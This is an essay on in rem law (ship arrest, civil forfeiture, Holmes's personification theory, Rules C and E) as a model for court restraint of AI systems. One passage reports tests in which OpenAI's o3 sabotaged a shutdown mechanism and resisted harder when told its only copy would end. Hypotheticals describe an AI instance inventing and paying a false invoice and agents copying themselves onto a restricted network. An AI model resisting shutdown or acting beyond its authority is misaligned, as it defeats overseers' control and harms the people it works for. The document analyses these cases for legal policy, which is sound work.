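# Proceeding against a thing: ship arrest and civil forfeiture as a model for restraining AI systems

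## What it means to proceed against a thing

An in rem ("against the thing") proceeding is a court case against property, which lawyers call the res. The res can be a ship, a sum of money or a book. The judgment settles rights in that property and binds everyone who has an interest in it, including people who never came to court. Most lawsuits are in personam, meaning that the plaintiff names a person as defendant and the judgment applies to that person's duties and assets. Courts have long found the in rem form useful when the person behind a harm was abroad or unknown and the property was nearby. The victim of an AI system may be in a similar position, with a loss to recover, several companies and users who blame one another, and software that somebody ought to stop.

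On 5 June 2024, for example, the Liberian-flagged container ship *MSC Michigan VII* was heading down the Cooper River out of Charleston, South Carolina, when the bridge crew found that the engine did not respond to the throttle. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Loss of Speed Control Aboard Containership MSC Michigan VII*, estimates that the ship's wake caused more than $500,000 in damage to vessels and facilities along the river. One terminal company, Carver Maritime, complained that the wake had pulled a moored bulk carrier away from its pier until the lines went taut, then thrown it back against the pier.

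The container ship's registered owner and its manager were both companies in Cyprus. Carver sued them, but a judgment against a Cypriot company may be hard to collect in South Carolina, and Carver had heard that the ship would sail again on 10 June. Carver therefore asked the federal court in Charleston to seize the ship. The court agreed the same day and put a custodian in charge, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Arrested for Damages from “Runaway Exit” from Charleston* (2024). Carver wanted the court to auction the ship and use the proceeds to pay for the repairs.

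This seizure is an arrest, in which a court officer takes a ship or other property as security for a claim that the court has not yet decided. Nobody had proved anything against the ship's owner on 10 June, and the defence later blamed slack mooring lines on the other vessel. The arrest also gives the court its power over the case. According to guidance from the U.S. Marshals Service, which carries out such arrests, a court does not acquire admiralty jurisdiction until the property has been arrested within its district, unless the parties agree otherwise.

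A person who enters the case to assert an interest in the res is called a claimant. The term can confuse newcomers because a claimant in an in rem case is usually on the defending side. Carver was the plaintiff because it brought the suit, and an owner who came forward to defend its title to the ship would have been a claimant.

The court held the ship only briefly, releasing it after the manager guaranteed payment of whatever the court might find due, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC’s “Runaway” Containership Finally Departs After 45-Day Detention* (2024). The Coast Guard imposed the 45-day detention in that headline on safety grounds, and would have done so even if no pier owner had sued. Prosecutors also pursued the chief engineer, who agreed to plead guilty to failing to report a hazardous condition and to obstructing the investigation, according to The Maritime Executive's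 *Chief Engineer Pleads Guilty in 2024 MSC Runaway Incident in Charleston* (2025). That case was in personam, since the sentence would fall on him wherever the ship went. Carver's suit ended in a settlement on undisclosed terms, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC Settles Out of Court Over 2024 Runaway Ship Incident in Charleston*.

### Payment and forfeiture

Carver's case belongs to admiralty, the law of ships and shipping. The plaintiff in an admiralty case is usually a private party who wants money, such as a pier owner, an unpaid crew or a fuel supplier. Some of these creditors hold a maritime lien, a claim on the ship itself that follows it to a new owner. The arrest pressures whoever wants the ship back, and it usually ends with a payment or a promise of one. If nobody pays, the court can sell the ship and divide the proceeds.

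Civil forfeiture has the same form but a different purpose. The state is the plaintiff, and it takes title to property because of its link to an offence, without convicting anyone. In October 2023 federal prosecutors in New York filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture* (2023), which named as defendant the *Amadea*, a 348-foot yacht then lying in San Diego. The complaint identified the yacht by its International Maritime Organization number and covered its fixtures, manuals and stores, including "each lifeboat, tender, and other appurtenance". The government alleged that the yacht really belonged to Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire under American sanctions since 2018, and that payments for its upkeep had passed through American banks in breach of those sanctions.

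On paper, the yacht belonged to someone else. According to the complaint, title had passed through two newly formed companies in 2021, at a recorded price of €1 in the first transfer and an agreed €225 million in the next. To sue the true owner in person, the government would first have had to establish who he was. By proceeding against the yacht, it could seize the property first and leave anyone who claimed to own it to come forward. Two claimants did, and the caption of the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Eduard Yurievich Khudainatov* (2026) lists them as Khudainatov, a former head of the oil company Rosneft, and one of the companies from the chain of title. According to Bloomberg Government's *Russian Billionaire Can’t Scuttle $300 Million Yacht Forfeiture* (2026), the appeals court held that Khudainatov was probably a straw owner, who holds title for someone else, and that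 he lacked standing, the interest a person must show before a court will hear him. The yacht went to auction under a district court order, according to Marine Industry News' *Seized 106m superyacht Amadea sold at auction after US court ruling*.

A ship can be the defendant in either an arrest or a civil forfeiture case. The two differ in who sues and what happens to ownership of the ship, but they share much of their procedure. Prosecutors brought the *Amadea* case under federal rules that cover both, the Supplemental Rules for Admiralty or Maritime Claims and Asset Forfeiture Actions.

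Proceeding against a thing accounts for some odd American case names, such as *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency* and *United States v. One Book Called Ulysses*, the customs case over James Joyce's novel. An early example is *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1828. The government alleged that someone had exported Malaga wine from New York as sherry to collect the drawback, a refund of import duty on re-exported goods. According to the Court, an agent for the firm of Hazard & Williams then filed a claim to the wine. Although the casks were the named defendant, the government and the firm fought the case, and a jury found for the firm.

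*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) argues that, in modern law, naming casks of wine or a ship in a lawsuit does not treat them as persons or give them standing. The court uses the object to assert its authority over people who are absent or unknown, and its ruling binds any of them who have an interest in the object. (Judges have sometimes written as though the ship itself were the wrongdoer, which is a separate and older dispute.) On this account, an AI system could be the res in a lawsuit tomorrow without anyone having decided that it is a legal person or has a mind.

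### Weights, stored copies and instances

Naming the defendant was easy in both ship cases. There is only one *MSC Michigan VII*, so a marshal ordered to arrest it knows which ship to board. An order to detain "the AI" is much less clear because of how these systems run.

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude turns the user's text into numbers, then produces a reply by multiplying and adding them with many billions of other numbers, called the model weights. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the replies improve. When training stops, the developer fixes the weights, which determine how the model responds to any text it receives.

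Weights do nothing until a computer loads them from a file and starts to calculate. A stored copy is one file holding the weights on one storage system. An instance is one running use of the weights, with its own context (the text it is working from, including its instructions), memory and task. In ordinary use an instance does not change the weights, so what it picks up in one conversation does not carry over to others.

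Suppose a small company has trained one model. It stores a copy in each of three data centres and a fourth as a backup. Each data centre loads its copy onto ten groups of chips, and each group can carry on a hundred conversations at once, which makes 3 × 10 × 100 = 3,000 instances from a single set of weights. One instance is correcting a pupil's algebra, and another is explaining a lease to a tenant. A third, one of forty instances working on the same job for a trading firm, has access to the firm's bank account and has just paid an invoice that it made up. All three have identical weights and differ only in their contexts, and only one of the 3,000 contexts contains the false invoice.

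A judge now orders the company to hand over or shut down "the AI that did this". That phrase could refer to at least four different objects.

| What the order might mean | What it covers in the example | The trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | All four files and all 3,000 instances, with any copies held elsewhere | The pupil and the tenant lose their help too |
| One stored copy | One file | Three files remain, and instances already loaded into memory go on running |
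| One instance | The one that paid the invoice | The company can start another from the same weights, with the same instructions |
| A group of instances | The forty at the trading firm | Somebody has to say what makes them a group |

A copy of an AI agent may include only the weights, the weights with their standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far, and these copies will behave differently. An instance can also move among chips and data centres on several continents during a single conversation, which creates a problem for a court whose power depends on finding the property within its district.

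### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of this difficulty. It opens with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets a Claude agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, making eighteen Claudes in all. They consult a service built on another company's model, while a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router's settings and surveys nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. At some point, an AI that identified itself as a particular build of Claude approved a routing, but nobody will admit to it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist. The story raises the question of whether the eighteen Claudes were one actor or eighteen.

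Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each act of an AI to a human principal, the person it acts for, so that the law can hold that person to account. They compare it to the rules that require banks to know who their customers are. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another by sorting models, instances and swarms into lasting units, each with coherent goals.

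Thin identity is the more familiar problem, and it arises without AI. In the *Amadea* case, a chain of companies stood between the yacht and the person who, according to the government, enjoyed it. The case for thick identity is more contentious. Arbel and colleagues argue that people who train and use AI agents with reasonable care will still be unable to foresee or supervise everything the agents do, so the law will sometimes have to give the agents themselves a reason to behave. A penalty can do that only if it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, under a legal system that blames Anna whenever either misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for her sister, she has no reason to stop. If each twin is content so long as one of them gets her way, punishing either alone is useless and the law must treat the pair as a single agent. Whether 3,000 instances resemble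 the first pair of twins or the second depends on what the instances are trying to achieve, which an outsider has to infer from their behaviour.

Arbel and colleagues offer a little evidence on this point, citing tests by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held the only copy of them and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern to their copies. That may be right, but the warning said both that there were no other copies and that the shutdown was final, and the result does not show which mattered. Their proposed remedy does not depend on knowing this, because it would put AIs inside a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, and make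 the company answerable for them.

A court needs to establish less about a thing to arrest it than to punish it. It can hold a ship without attributing intentions to it and before anyone has traced the owner, but it must know which ship to hold. If model weights could take the ship's place, a judge might restrain an AI system without deciding whether eighteen Claudes are one actor or eighteen. Would acting against the weights avoid the need to say which instance the court is restraining, or would that problem return when an officer came to seize something? And whom would such a proceeding protect, and whom would it leave unheard, if the pupil and the tenant own no part of the weights and the instances have no standing?

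## Whether the ship itself is the wrongdoer

Lawyers have two explanations of Carver Maritime's arrest of the *MSC Michigan VII*. On the personification theory, the ship is the offender and owes the money for the damage it did, whoever owns it and whether or not the owner did anything wrong. On the procedural theory, a ship cannot owe anything, and the arrest is a way to reach its owner or to settle who has rights in it.

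Whether the law treats the ship itself as the wrongdoer usually makes no difference, because the owner employs the crew, is liable for their mistakes and comes to court to get the ship back. It matters when the owner is blameless, or when the plaintiff has already sued the owner somewhere else.

### Oxen, swords and ships

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, wrote the best-known history of the personification theory. In *The Common Law* (1881), he argued that early law aimed at revenge on whatever had done the harm, and that compensation came later.

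Holmes's main Roman example is noxal surrender. Under the Twelve Tables, a code of 451 BC, the owner of an animal that had done damage had to hand it over or pay for the damage. The same rule covered wrongs by slaves and children. Later Roman jurists explained surrender as a kindness to the owner, who could never lose more than the animal or slave was worth. Holmes thought surrender came first, and that payment began as a way for the owner to buy off the victim's revenge. As evidence, he noted that the victim sued whoever owned the animal at the time of the suit. A law meant to punish carelessness would have held liable whoever controlled the animal when it did the damage. Liability went with the animal, much as a maritime lien goes with a ship, and if a wild animal escaped, its former owner owed nothing.

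The English deodand, a thing "given to God", extended this treatment to lifeless objects. When an object killed someone, the coroner valued it and the king took it, in theory to spend for the good of the victim's soul. If a man drowned in a well, the well had to be filled up. A law book of about 1530 explains that if a killer used a borrowed sword, the sword was forfeit although "no default is in the owner". (American forfeiture statutes now generally give an innocent owner a defence.) If a horse struck a man and was sold before he died, the buyer lost the horse. Until the nineteenth century, an English indictment for homicide had to state what the weapon was worth, sixpence for a penknife for example, so that the Crown could claim it.

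Medieval judges gave particular weight to whether the object had been moving, so forfeiture extended to ships. If someone fell from a ship in fresh water and drowned, the ship was forfeited. Holmes also cited a fifteenth-century manuscript from the reign of Henry VI, according to which the admiral took ships in the same way for deaths at sea. He inferred that the same principle had made ships liable to private victims, and that admiralty's peculiar rules made sense only if courts had treated a ship "as if endowed with personality".

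Holmes illustrated those rules with a collision between two ships, the *Ticonderoga* and the *Melampus*. The *Ticonderoga* is entirely at fault, but its owner is not personally liable because the ship is leased out and the lessee's captain is in charge. The *Melampus*'s owner can still have the *Ticonderoga* arrested and sold. Someone run down by a livery stable's customer could not do the same to the stable's horse and wagon. Holmes thought treating the ship as a person also explained why a shipowner could end his liability by handing over the ship. He thought sailors lost their wages when a ship sank, but kept a claim on any part of it that came ashore, because the ship itself was their debtor.

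The step from the deodand to ship arrest is the weakest part of this history. A deodand went to the Crown after a death, whereas an arrest pays a private creditor, whose complaint may be only a broken contract. Holmes had some evidence that the admiral confiscated ships, but he connected this to private claims only by saying that a common principle "seems most likely". An authority from the reign of James I traced the practice of suing the ship alone back to Henry VI's time, but Holmes admitted he could not find the earlier source.

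There are at least two other accounts of where ship arrest came from. In one, which Holmes discussed and rejected, victims seized the thing that had hurt them as security until somebody paid. Holmes objected that the oldest laws destroyed the offending thing, as when an ox was stoned to death, which made it poor security. His objection holds for the ox, but admiralty courts sold ships and paid creditors with the money. The other account appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The China*, a collision case from its December 1868 term. Justice Swayne traced the ship's liability to the commercial usages of the Middle Ages, under which creditors had a claim on the vessel and the owner could escape liability by abandoning it to them. This account does not depend on treating the ship as guilty. Alexander and colleagues mention a suggestion that in rem jurisdiction may descend from the deodand, but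 they treat it only as a possibility, and the evidence probably supports no more than that.

Holmes did not believe in guilty ships himself. He wrote of a "metaphysical confusion", and said that "the ship has to pay for it" was a dramatic way to describe a court selling one person's property to pay for another's wrong. He also came close to the procedural theory when he accepted that arrest had survived partly because it was convenient, since a foreign owner's ship was often the only security within reach.

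### The offending ship in American courts

American judges described the ship itself as the offender when they had to decide whether the government could take a vessel without convicting anyone. *The Palmyra* (1827) concerned a brig that an American warship, the *Grampus*, had captured on suspicion of piracy. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, witnesses testified about attacks on two other vessels and about a crew with a "predatory spirit". The brig carried an expired commission, a government licence to attack enemy shipping. A crew that relied on such a document in good faith might still escape punishment as pirates, so if forfeiture required a conviction, the government might never be able to take the ship.

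In the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Palmyra*, Justice Joseph Story held that the government could proceed against a ship without first convicting anyone. He described the in rem case as "independent of, and wholly unaffected by any criminal proceeding in personam". He also wrote that the law considered the thing as the offender, then corrected himself: "or rather the offence is primarily attached to the thing". The correction makes the claim easier to accept, because an offence can attach to a brig as a mortgage attaches to a house, without anyone supposing that the brig intended it.

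Story used the passage again in *The Malek Adhel* (1844), alongside an earlier judgment by Chief Justice John Marshall. Marshall had agreed that "inanimate matter can commit no offence", but he reasoned that a crew puts a ship in motion and a master directs the crew, so "the vessel acts and speaks by the master". He concluded that the state could forfeit a vessel for an offence its owner had neither authorised nor wanted. Holmes observed that the judges knew a ship was no more alive than a mill-wheel and still thought it reasonable to treat one as an offender. In Marshall's reasoning, though, the ship's offence consists entirely of what people on board did.

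### When the owner is blameless

*The China* tested the theory on a ship whose owners had not chosen the man in charge. On 15 July 1863 the British steamship *China* was leaving New York for Liverpool under a licensed pilot. New York law required the master of a foreign ship to take a pilot or pay the fee anyway, and the first pilot to offer his services had a right to the job. The pilot steered the *China* into the brig *Kentucky* near Sandy Hook, sinking the brig. The crew had obeyed his orders, and nobody disputed that he alone was at fault.

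The *China*'s owners argued that it was unjust to make them pay for damage caused by a pilot whom the state had forced on them. English courts would have agreed, because in England the ship was not liable unless its owners were. An earlier American pilot case, reported as *Smith v. The Creole et al*, had left open whether a ship could be liable when its owners were not personally liable. The U.S. Supreme Court held that it could. The collision created a maritime lien on the ship at the moment of impact, so the *Kentucky*'s owners could collect from the *China* without showing that the pilot was the servant of its owners.

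Three decades later another pier owner, without that lien, recovered nothing. On 10 December 1892 the French steamer *La Bretagne*, leaving New York for Le Havre, struck a pier and did more than $13,000 of damage. A compulsory pilot was again in charge and solely at fault. The pier's owner sued the French shipping line in personam and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901). The Court held that at common law an employer is liable for his servant's wrongs because he chose the servant and gives him orders. The shipping line had not chosen this pilot, so it was not liable.

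The Court accepted *The China* and quoted a later description of that ruling, in which the vessel "is herself considered as the wrongdoer". In both cases New York had imposed the pilot, and only the pilot had been negligent. The *Kentucky*'s owners could be paid out of the ship. But admiralty courts did not then hear claims for damage on land (Congress has since removed that limit), so that remedy was not open to the pier's owner, who could get nothing from the shipping line either.

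The two cases show that a ship can be liable when its owner is not, but not that the ship has to be a wrongdoer. Justice Clifford, joined by Justice Field, agreed with the result in *The China* for reasons that concerned the owner. He reasoned that a shipowner knows a port's rules before sending a ship there, and by sending it agrees that the ship will be liable for an unlawful collision. Clifford also doubted that New York had really compelled anyone to take a pilot.

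Justice Swayne also gave practical reasons in his majority opinion. The pilot worked for the benefit of the ship, the owner paid him, and the master could remove him if he was drunk or plainly incompetent. A claim against the pilot alone would often be worthless, especially when the loss was large. These arguments are about which people should bear a loss, and they don't depend on calling the ship an offender. The *China*'s owners still paid in the end, because their steamer stood to be sold. Personification limited their liability for the pilot's mistake to the steamer's value.

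### The House of Lords rejects personification

The English courts eventually had to choose between the theories in a case over a cargo of munitions, which the Indian government shipped from Sweden to Cochin aboard the *Indian Grace* in 1987. A fire broke out in one hold, and the crew threw some of the cargo overboard. The government sued the shipping company in India for the missing items, which were 51 shells and a small item described as "charge green bag", according to *Republic of India and Others v India Steamship Co Ltd* (1992), a note on an earlier stage of the case. The government won the equivalent of about £7,200.

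Meanwhile it had started an in rem case in London for about £2.6 million, arguing that heat had ruined everything else in the hold. It served the writ on a sister ship, another vessel owned by the same company. The court released that ship after the company's insurer provided security.

Section 34 of Britain's Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982 stops a plaintiff who has won a judgment abroad from suing the same party again in England on the same cause of action. The £2.6 million therefore depended on whether the defendant was the same in both cases. The Indian government said that it had sued a company in India and was now suing a ship, while the company said that it had been the defendant both times.

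The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided for the company on 16 October 1997, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* (1997). Lawyers know the case as *The Indian Grace (No 2)* and usually cite it by the 1998 law report. The judges regarded personification as a fiction that English law had outgrown, according to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*. Once the plaintiff serves the writ, or the owner acknowledges it, the owner is in substance the defendant.

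The judges relied partly on cases about state immunity. English courts had long held that a person who serves a writ on a foreign government's ship is suing the government, which is hard to explain if the ship is the only defendant. They also relied on *The Dictator* (1892), under which an owner who defends his ship in court exposes himself to personal liability. And they thought that a second trial would defeat the purpose of section 34, which is to stop people litigating the same matter twice. The Indian government lost the chance to recover £2.6 million because it already had a judgment for the shells.

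The personification theory is hard to reconcile with service of the writ on the sister ship, which had not carried the cargo and could not be called the offender. The procedural theory explains the service easily, because the company was the alleged debtor and owned both ships.

Maritime liens are harder for the procedural theory to explain, and Lord Steyn set them aside in the leading speech. Suppose a ship causes a collision and its owner sells it a week later to a buyer who knows nothing about the collision. The holder of the lien can still have the ship arrested. The buyer did nothing and owes nothing, so it is odd to call him the real wrongdoer. A defender of the theory can reply that a lien is a right in property, like a mortgage, which can bind someone who buys a house without making the house a debtor. That seems a good reply, but it relies on the version of the theory in which arrest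 settles rights in the ship. The version in which arrest reaches the person who owes the money does not cover this buyer.

### From defendant to legal person

Being a defendant does not make a ship a legal person, since ordinary goods can be defendants too. Casks of Malaga wine were the defendant in the 1828 case, and in 1941 the U.S. government proceeded against eleven and a quarter dozen packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness."

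Alexander and colleagues use both cases to support a broader argument about legal persons, of which they recognise two kinds. A natural person, such as a human being, has rights because of what he or she is. A fictional person, such as a company, is an arrangement of rights and duties among people, which the law can create and abolish. They count even a river with legal personhood as a fictional person, since the person is strictly an organisation of humans with duties concerning the river. They think a ship or a packet of powder is neither kind, and that attempts to mix the categories end in incoherence. Their example is slavery, under which the law treated human beings as persons for some purposes and property for others.

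In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) regard personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by an entity and others owed to it, which a society can divide as it finds useful. On this view, the law need not choose between person and thing. An entity could be open to punishment without having a vote, or could make contracts without anybody deciding whether it was conscious. New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017, is an example of an entity to which people owe duties. Leibo and colleagues say that maritime law personified ships because owners were distant or hidden behind shell companies. They suggest that courts might similarly "arrest" the software of an AI agent whose owner has died or cannot be found.

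Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "person", since both papers accept that a court can sell a ship and that the ship has no mind. Leibo and colleagues are right that the law can assign liability to a thing without giving it rights, as the Supreme Court did in *The China*. The *China*'s owners were known, in court and blameless, so the case does not fit Alexander and colleagues' description of in rem jurisdiction as a way to deal with absent or unknown owners.

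Selling the *China* would not have harmed the ship. It would have gone back to sea under new owners, and the old ones would have borne the loss. Arresting a ship works because somebody wants it back. The ship cases are therefore good authority for giving plaintiffs something to sue when they cannot reach the owner, but much weaker authority for holding the thing itself answerable for its conduct, which is what Leibo and colleagues want for an ownerless agent.

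### A thing that can act

A ship acts only through people. When Marshall wrote that a vessel speaks by its master, he was attributing a person's conduct to the ship. In the trading-firm example, one AI instance invented an invoice and paid it, and there may be no person whose decision a court could attribute to the AI in the same way. A court that called the AI the wrongdoer would be applying the personification theory more literally than Marshall did.

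Roman law had already dealt with property that could act. A slave could plan and commit a theft, and be guilty of it. Under noxal surrender, the victim sued the slave's master, who could either pay or hand over the slave for the victim to do with as he liked. Holmes found that in the older law a master who had known about the offence seems to have risked no more than one who had not, unless perhaps the slave was merely his tool. The master therefore had a reason to let the slave take the blame.

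An AI company might be in the master's position. If the AI system is the offender and surrendering it ends the matter, the company may prefer to give up the system rather than explain its own training or supervision of it. Personification would blame the AI without letting it answer the accusation, and the company, as the only party entitled to speak, might gain by agreeing that the AI was at fault. The court would also still have to decide which instance or group of instances was the offender.

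On the procedural theory, the court neither blames the AI system nor gives it a say. The system's actions are evidence in a dispute between people about who must pay and who owns what. The judge can hold the company's property as security without deciding whether software can be guilty or identifying the guilty instance. But to stop the false payments, the judge would still have to know which instances to shut down. And if the agent has no owner, the arrest cannot bring anyone to court, so the judge is left to decide what happens to the property.

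## How a ship is arrested, released and sold

An American judge can order a ship's arrest without choosing between the personification and procedural theories. The plaintiff needs a claim that permits arrest and a ship that the court can seize. Rule C of the Supplemental Rules covers how an in rem case starts, and Rule E covers seizure, release and sale. Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* reprints both rules, and CustomsMobile's *Rule C. In Rem Actions*, last checked for updates in July 2026, has the same text of Rule C.

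### From complaint to hearing

The plaintiff must have either a maritime lien or a statute that allows an in rem case. A lien can arise without paperwork, from a collision like the *China*'s or from an unpaid bill for fuel or repairs that the owner ordered. A landlord owed rent on the shipping company's offices has no lien on its ships and would have to sue the company.

The complaint must be verified, meaning that somebody swears it is true. It must describe the ship "with reasonable particularity" and state that the ship is in the court's district or will be there during the case. A judge then reads the papers without hearing from the owner, who usually doesn't know about them. If the conditions for an in rem case appear to exist, the judge must order the clerk to issue a warrant. When a ship is about to leave and no judge is available, the plaintiff's lawyer can get the warrant from the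 clerk by certifying that the matter is urgent. The plaintiff may later have to prove the urgency.

Only a marshal can serve the warrant on a ship, and only within the district. He takes possession or, if that is impracticable, posts a copy of the warrant in a conspicuous place on the ship and leaves the papers with whoever is in charge. He can also ask customs to refuse the ship clearance to sail. The plaintiff initially pays for the arrest. Under the Eastern District of Michigan's *LR E.1*, the marshal collects the cost of service, his insurance and ten days of keeper's fees before he makes the arrest.

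Suppose the marshal in Charleston served the warrant on the *MSC Michigan VII* on 10 June 2024, and nobody offered security. Anyone who claimed to own the ship, or to have a right to possess it, would have had 14 days, until 24 June, to file a verified statement of interest. After filing, that person would have had 21 days to answer the complaint, until 15 July at the latest. If the ship was still under arrest after 24 June, Carver would have had to advertise the arrest promptly in a local newspaper. The court can extend all these time limits.

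Rule E entitles anyone who claims an interest in the ship to a prompt hearing before trial, at which the plaintiff must show why the arrest should stand. This does not apply in federal forfeiture cases. The rule does not define "prompt" in days, so some courts have set their own limit. In 2009 the District of Alaska changed its limit from three court days to seven days.

English procedure is similar in outline. Under Part 61 of the Civil Procedure Rules, the Admiralty Court issues the warrant without hearing from the owner, and the plaintiff undertakes to pay the Admiralty Marshal's expenses. The main difference is that the Senior Courts Act 1981 allows arrest for many ordinary shipping debts that carry no maritime lien. It also sometimes allows arrest of a sister ship. Unlike a lien, these statutory rights follow a ship to its buyer only if the plaintiff started the case before the sale.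 An owner who expects an arrest can file a caution against arrest, promising to come to court and give security. Anyone who then arrests the ship without good reason may have to compensate the owner.

### Seizure without notice

The owner of an arrested ship may first hear of the case when the marshal comes aboard. In *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp.* (1969) and *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down state laws that let creditors freeze a debtor's wages or repossess her stove without a hearing. Shipowners then argued that ship arrest had the same defect. Under the version of Rule C in force at the time, the clerk issued the warrant as soon as the plaintiff filed the complaint, and no judge had to read the complaint.

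A federal judge in Louisiana agreed with them in *Karl Senner, Inc. v. M/V Acadian Valor*, a suit over an unpaid bill for services. The plaintiff had sued both the ship and its owner, a Louisiana company, in the same case. After hearing an argument based on *Fuentes*, Judge Arceneaux (1980) dismissed the claim against the ship. *Admiralty—Procedure for Maritime Action In Rem Found Unconstitutional* (Karic, 1981) summarises the ruling as holding that an arrest violates due process if the court already has personal jurisdiction over the owner and the ship is seized without notice, a hearing or a judge's involvement. The ruling left open what should happen when the owner is abroad and the court can reach only the ship.

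Two appeals courts upheld Rule C late the following year. In the first case, *Amstar Corporation v. S/S Alexandros T*, a ship owned by a company in Cyprus had carried 4,000 long tons of raw sugar from Nicaragua to Baltimore. Seawater had come in through rusty hatch covers and wet the sugar, so the buyer had the ship arrested. Judge Butzner (1981) wrote that he had "little doubt" Rule C would be invalid if the cases on wages and stoves governed it. He held that they did not, because a person with a maritime lien already has an interest in the ship and is enforcing it.

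That distinction is weaker than it looks, because the shop in *Fuentes* kept legal title to the stove until the customer finished paying, and the Supreme Court still required a hearing. Butzner's practical argument is better. An owner who received advance notice of an arrest could order the master to put to sea, and the lien would then be worthless in that port. Butzner also observed that the arrest gives notice, since the master knows at once and will tell the owner or the insurer. He held that the Constitution entitles an owner who challenges the arrest to a prompt hearing afterward, at which the plaintiff must show probable cause.

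The second decision, *Merchants National Bank of Mobile v. Dredge General G. L. Gillespie*, came from the appeals court above Arceneaux's. Judge John R. Brown (1981) asked how a creditor could stop a ship due to leave at midnight on a Saturday. His case concerned the vessels of a floating gravel business on the Mississippi, and he conceded that an inland barge was unlikely to leave the jurisdiction overnight. He relied instead on slower risks, such as damage, rust and new liens, and on the value of one rule for both tankers and barges. Brown also thought that a judge could not fairly assess a complicated claim before the arrest, and that refusing the arrest might end the case without a trial.

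Brown gave weight to a local rule that promised owners a quick hearing after a seizure. But the marshal arrested these vessels on 18 July 1979, and the district court heard evidence in December. In April 1980, when the owners had been without their vessels for nine months, the court refused to release them.

The rule-makers then gave shipowners much of what the appeals courts had refused to order. Their 1985 amendments, printed in U.S. Reports' *Rules of Civil Procedure*, added the prompt hearing and required plaintiffs who bypass the judge to show that the matter was urgent. Butzner had said that such changes might be a good idea, but that the Constitution did not require them.

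These decisions would give limited help to someone who wanted to seize model weights without warning. The argument from mobility applies easily, because a company with notice could copy a file abroad before the officer arrived. But the argument from the lien doesn't apply, because a firm that lost money to a false invoice has no existing interest in the weights of the model that wrote it. A court would therefore probably start from the cases on wages and stoves. In *Fuentes* the Supreme Court said that the few seizures it had allowed without a prior hearing served an important public interest, met a special need for speed, and were decided on by a government official under a narrowly drawn statute. A regulator might meet those conditions if Congress passed such a statute, but a private plaintiff would have trouble with the last one.

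### Damages for wrongful arrest

An owner who wins the hearing gets the ship back but rarely gets compensation for the time it spent idle. The Fifth Circuit held in *Frontera Fruit Co. v. Dowling* (1937) that to recover damages, he must prove the plaintiff arrested the ship with bad faith, malice or gross negligence. A plaintiff who honestly followed a competent lawyer's advice has a complete defence.

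English law has a similar test, which comes from *The Evangelismos* (1858). The plaintiffs in that case arrested a ship after a collision but failed to prove that it was the one involved. The Privy Council refused the owners damages because the plaintiffs had acted honestly and with some reason for their belief. English courts also don't require a plaintiff to promise compensation before arresting a ship, although they usually require that promise from someone who asks to freeze another person's assets. When a bank arrested the *Alkyon*, the ship's owner asked for such a promise, and the Court of Appeal refused to require it in 2018.

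Under this standard, a plaintiff who arrested the wrong company's model in good faith would owe that company nothing. The arrest could stop all 3,000 instances, and the company, the pupil and the tenant would each bear their own losses.

### When money takes the ship's place

Most owners want the ship back long before the trial, and Rule E requires its release once they give adequate security. This may be a bond, in which a financial firm promises to pay the judgment, or a letter from the owner's insurer. If the parties can't agree on the amount, the court sets a figure that covers the claim with interest and costs, up to twice the claim or the value of the ship, whichever is smaller. For a claim of $1m, the limit is $2m if the ship is worth $10m, but $1.5m if the ship is worth only that much.

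The *Alexandros T* was released from custody after its owner's insurer provided a letter as security. The sugar company's claim then attached to the security instead of the ship, so the ship's location didn't matter when the court later awarded the company $150,882.06. After such a release, the plaintiff ordinarily cannot arrest the same ship again for the same debt. The release let the owner keep his business running at no loss to the plaintiff.

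The exchange is fair because the sugar company wanted money and had no use for an old cargo ship. It stops being fair when the plaintiff is worried about what the property will do next. If the trading firm persuaded a court to arrest the weights of the model that invented an invoice, the AI company could post a bond for the loss. The court would then release the weights, the company would restart the model's instances, and one of them might invent another invoice the same day. The bond would cover the first loss without preventing a second, and a rich company could keep posting bonds for a long time.

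The manager's guarantee in Charleston could cover the cost of Carver's pier, but the engine of the *MSC Michigan VII* still did not respond to the throttle, so the Coast Guard kept detaining the ship.

Rule E makes an exception for ownership disputes, where money is a poor substitute for the ship. The owner then has no automatic right to release on a bond, and the judge decides whether to release the ship and on what terms. In *Trueman v. Historic Steamtug New York*, Judge Kahn (2000) dealt with such a dispute over a tug built in 1896 and apparently the last of its class. Steven Trueman said he had spent $150,000 repairing it and getting it out of the Erie Canal. Kahn first held that Trueman had neither a lien nor a valid claim to title, then reversed himself on title and gave him the tug. A bond for its market value would have been little use to Trueman, who wanted the tug itself. Such a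 case still settles only who gets the vessel, and the winner is free to sail it. Congress has also excluded forfeiture seizures from the general statute on release by bond, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 28, §2464*, so owners in those cases cannot use it to get the property released.

### Sale and the order of payment

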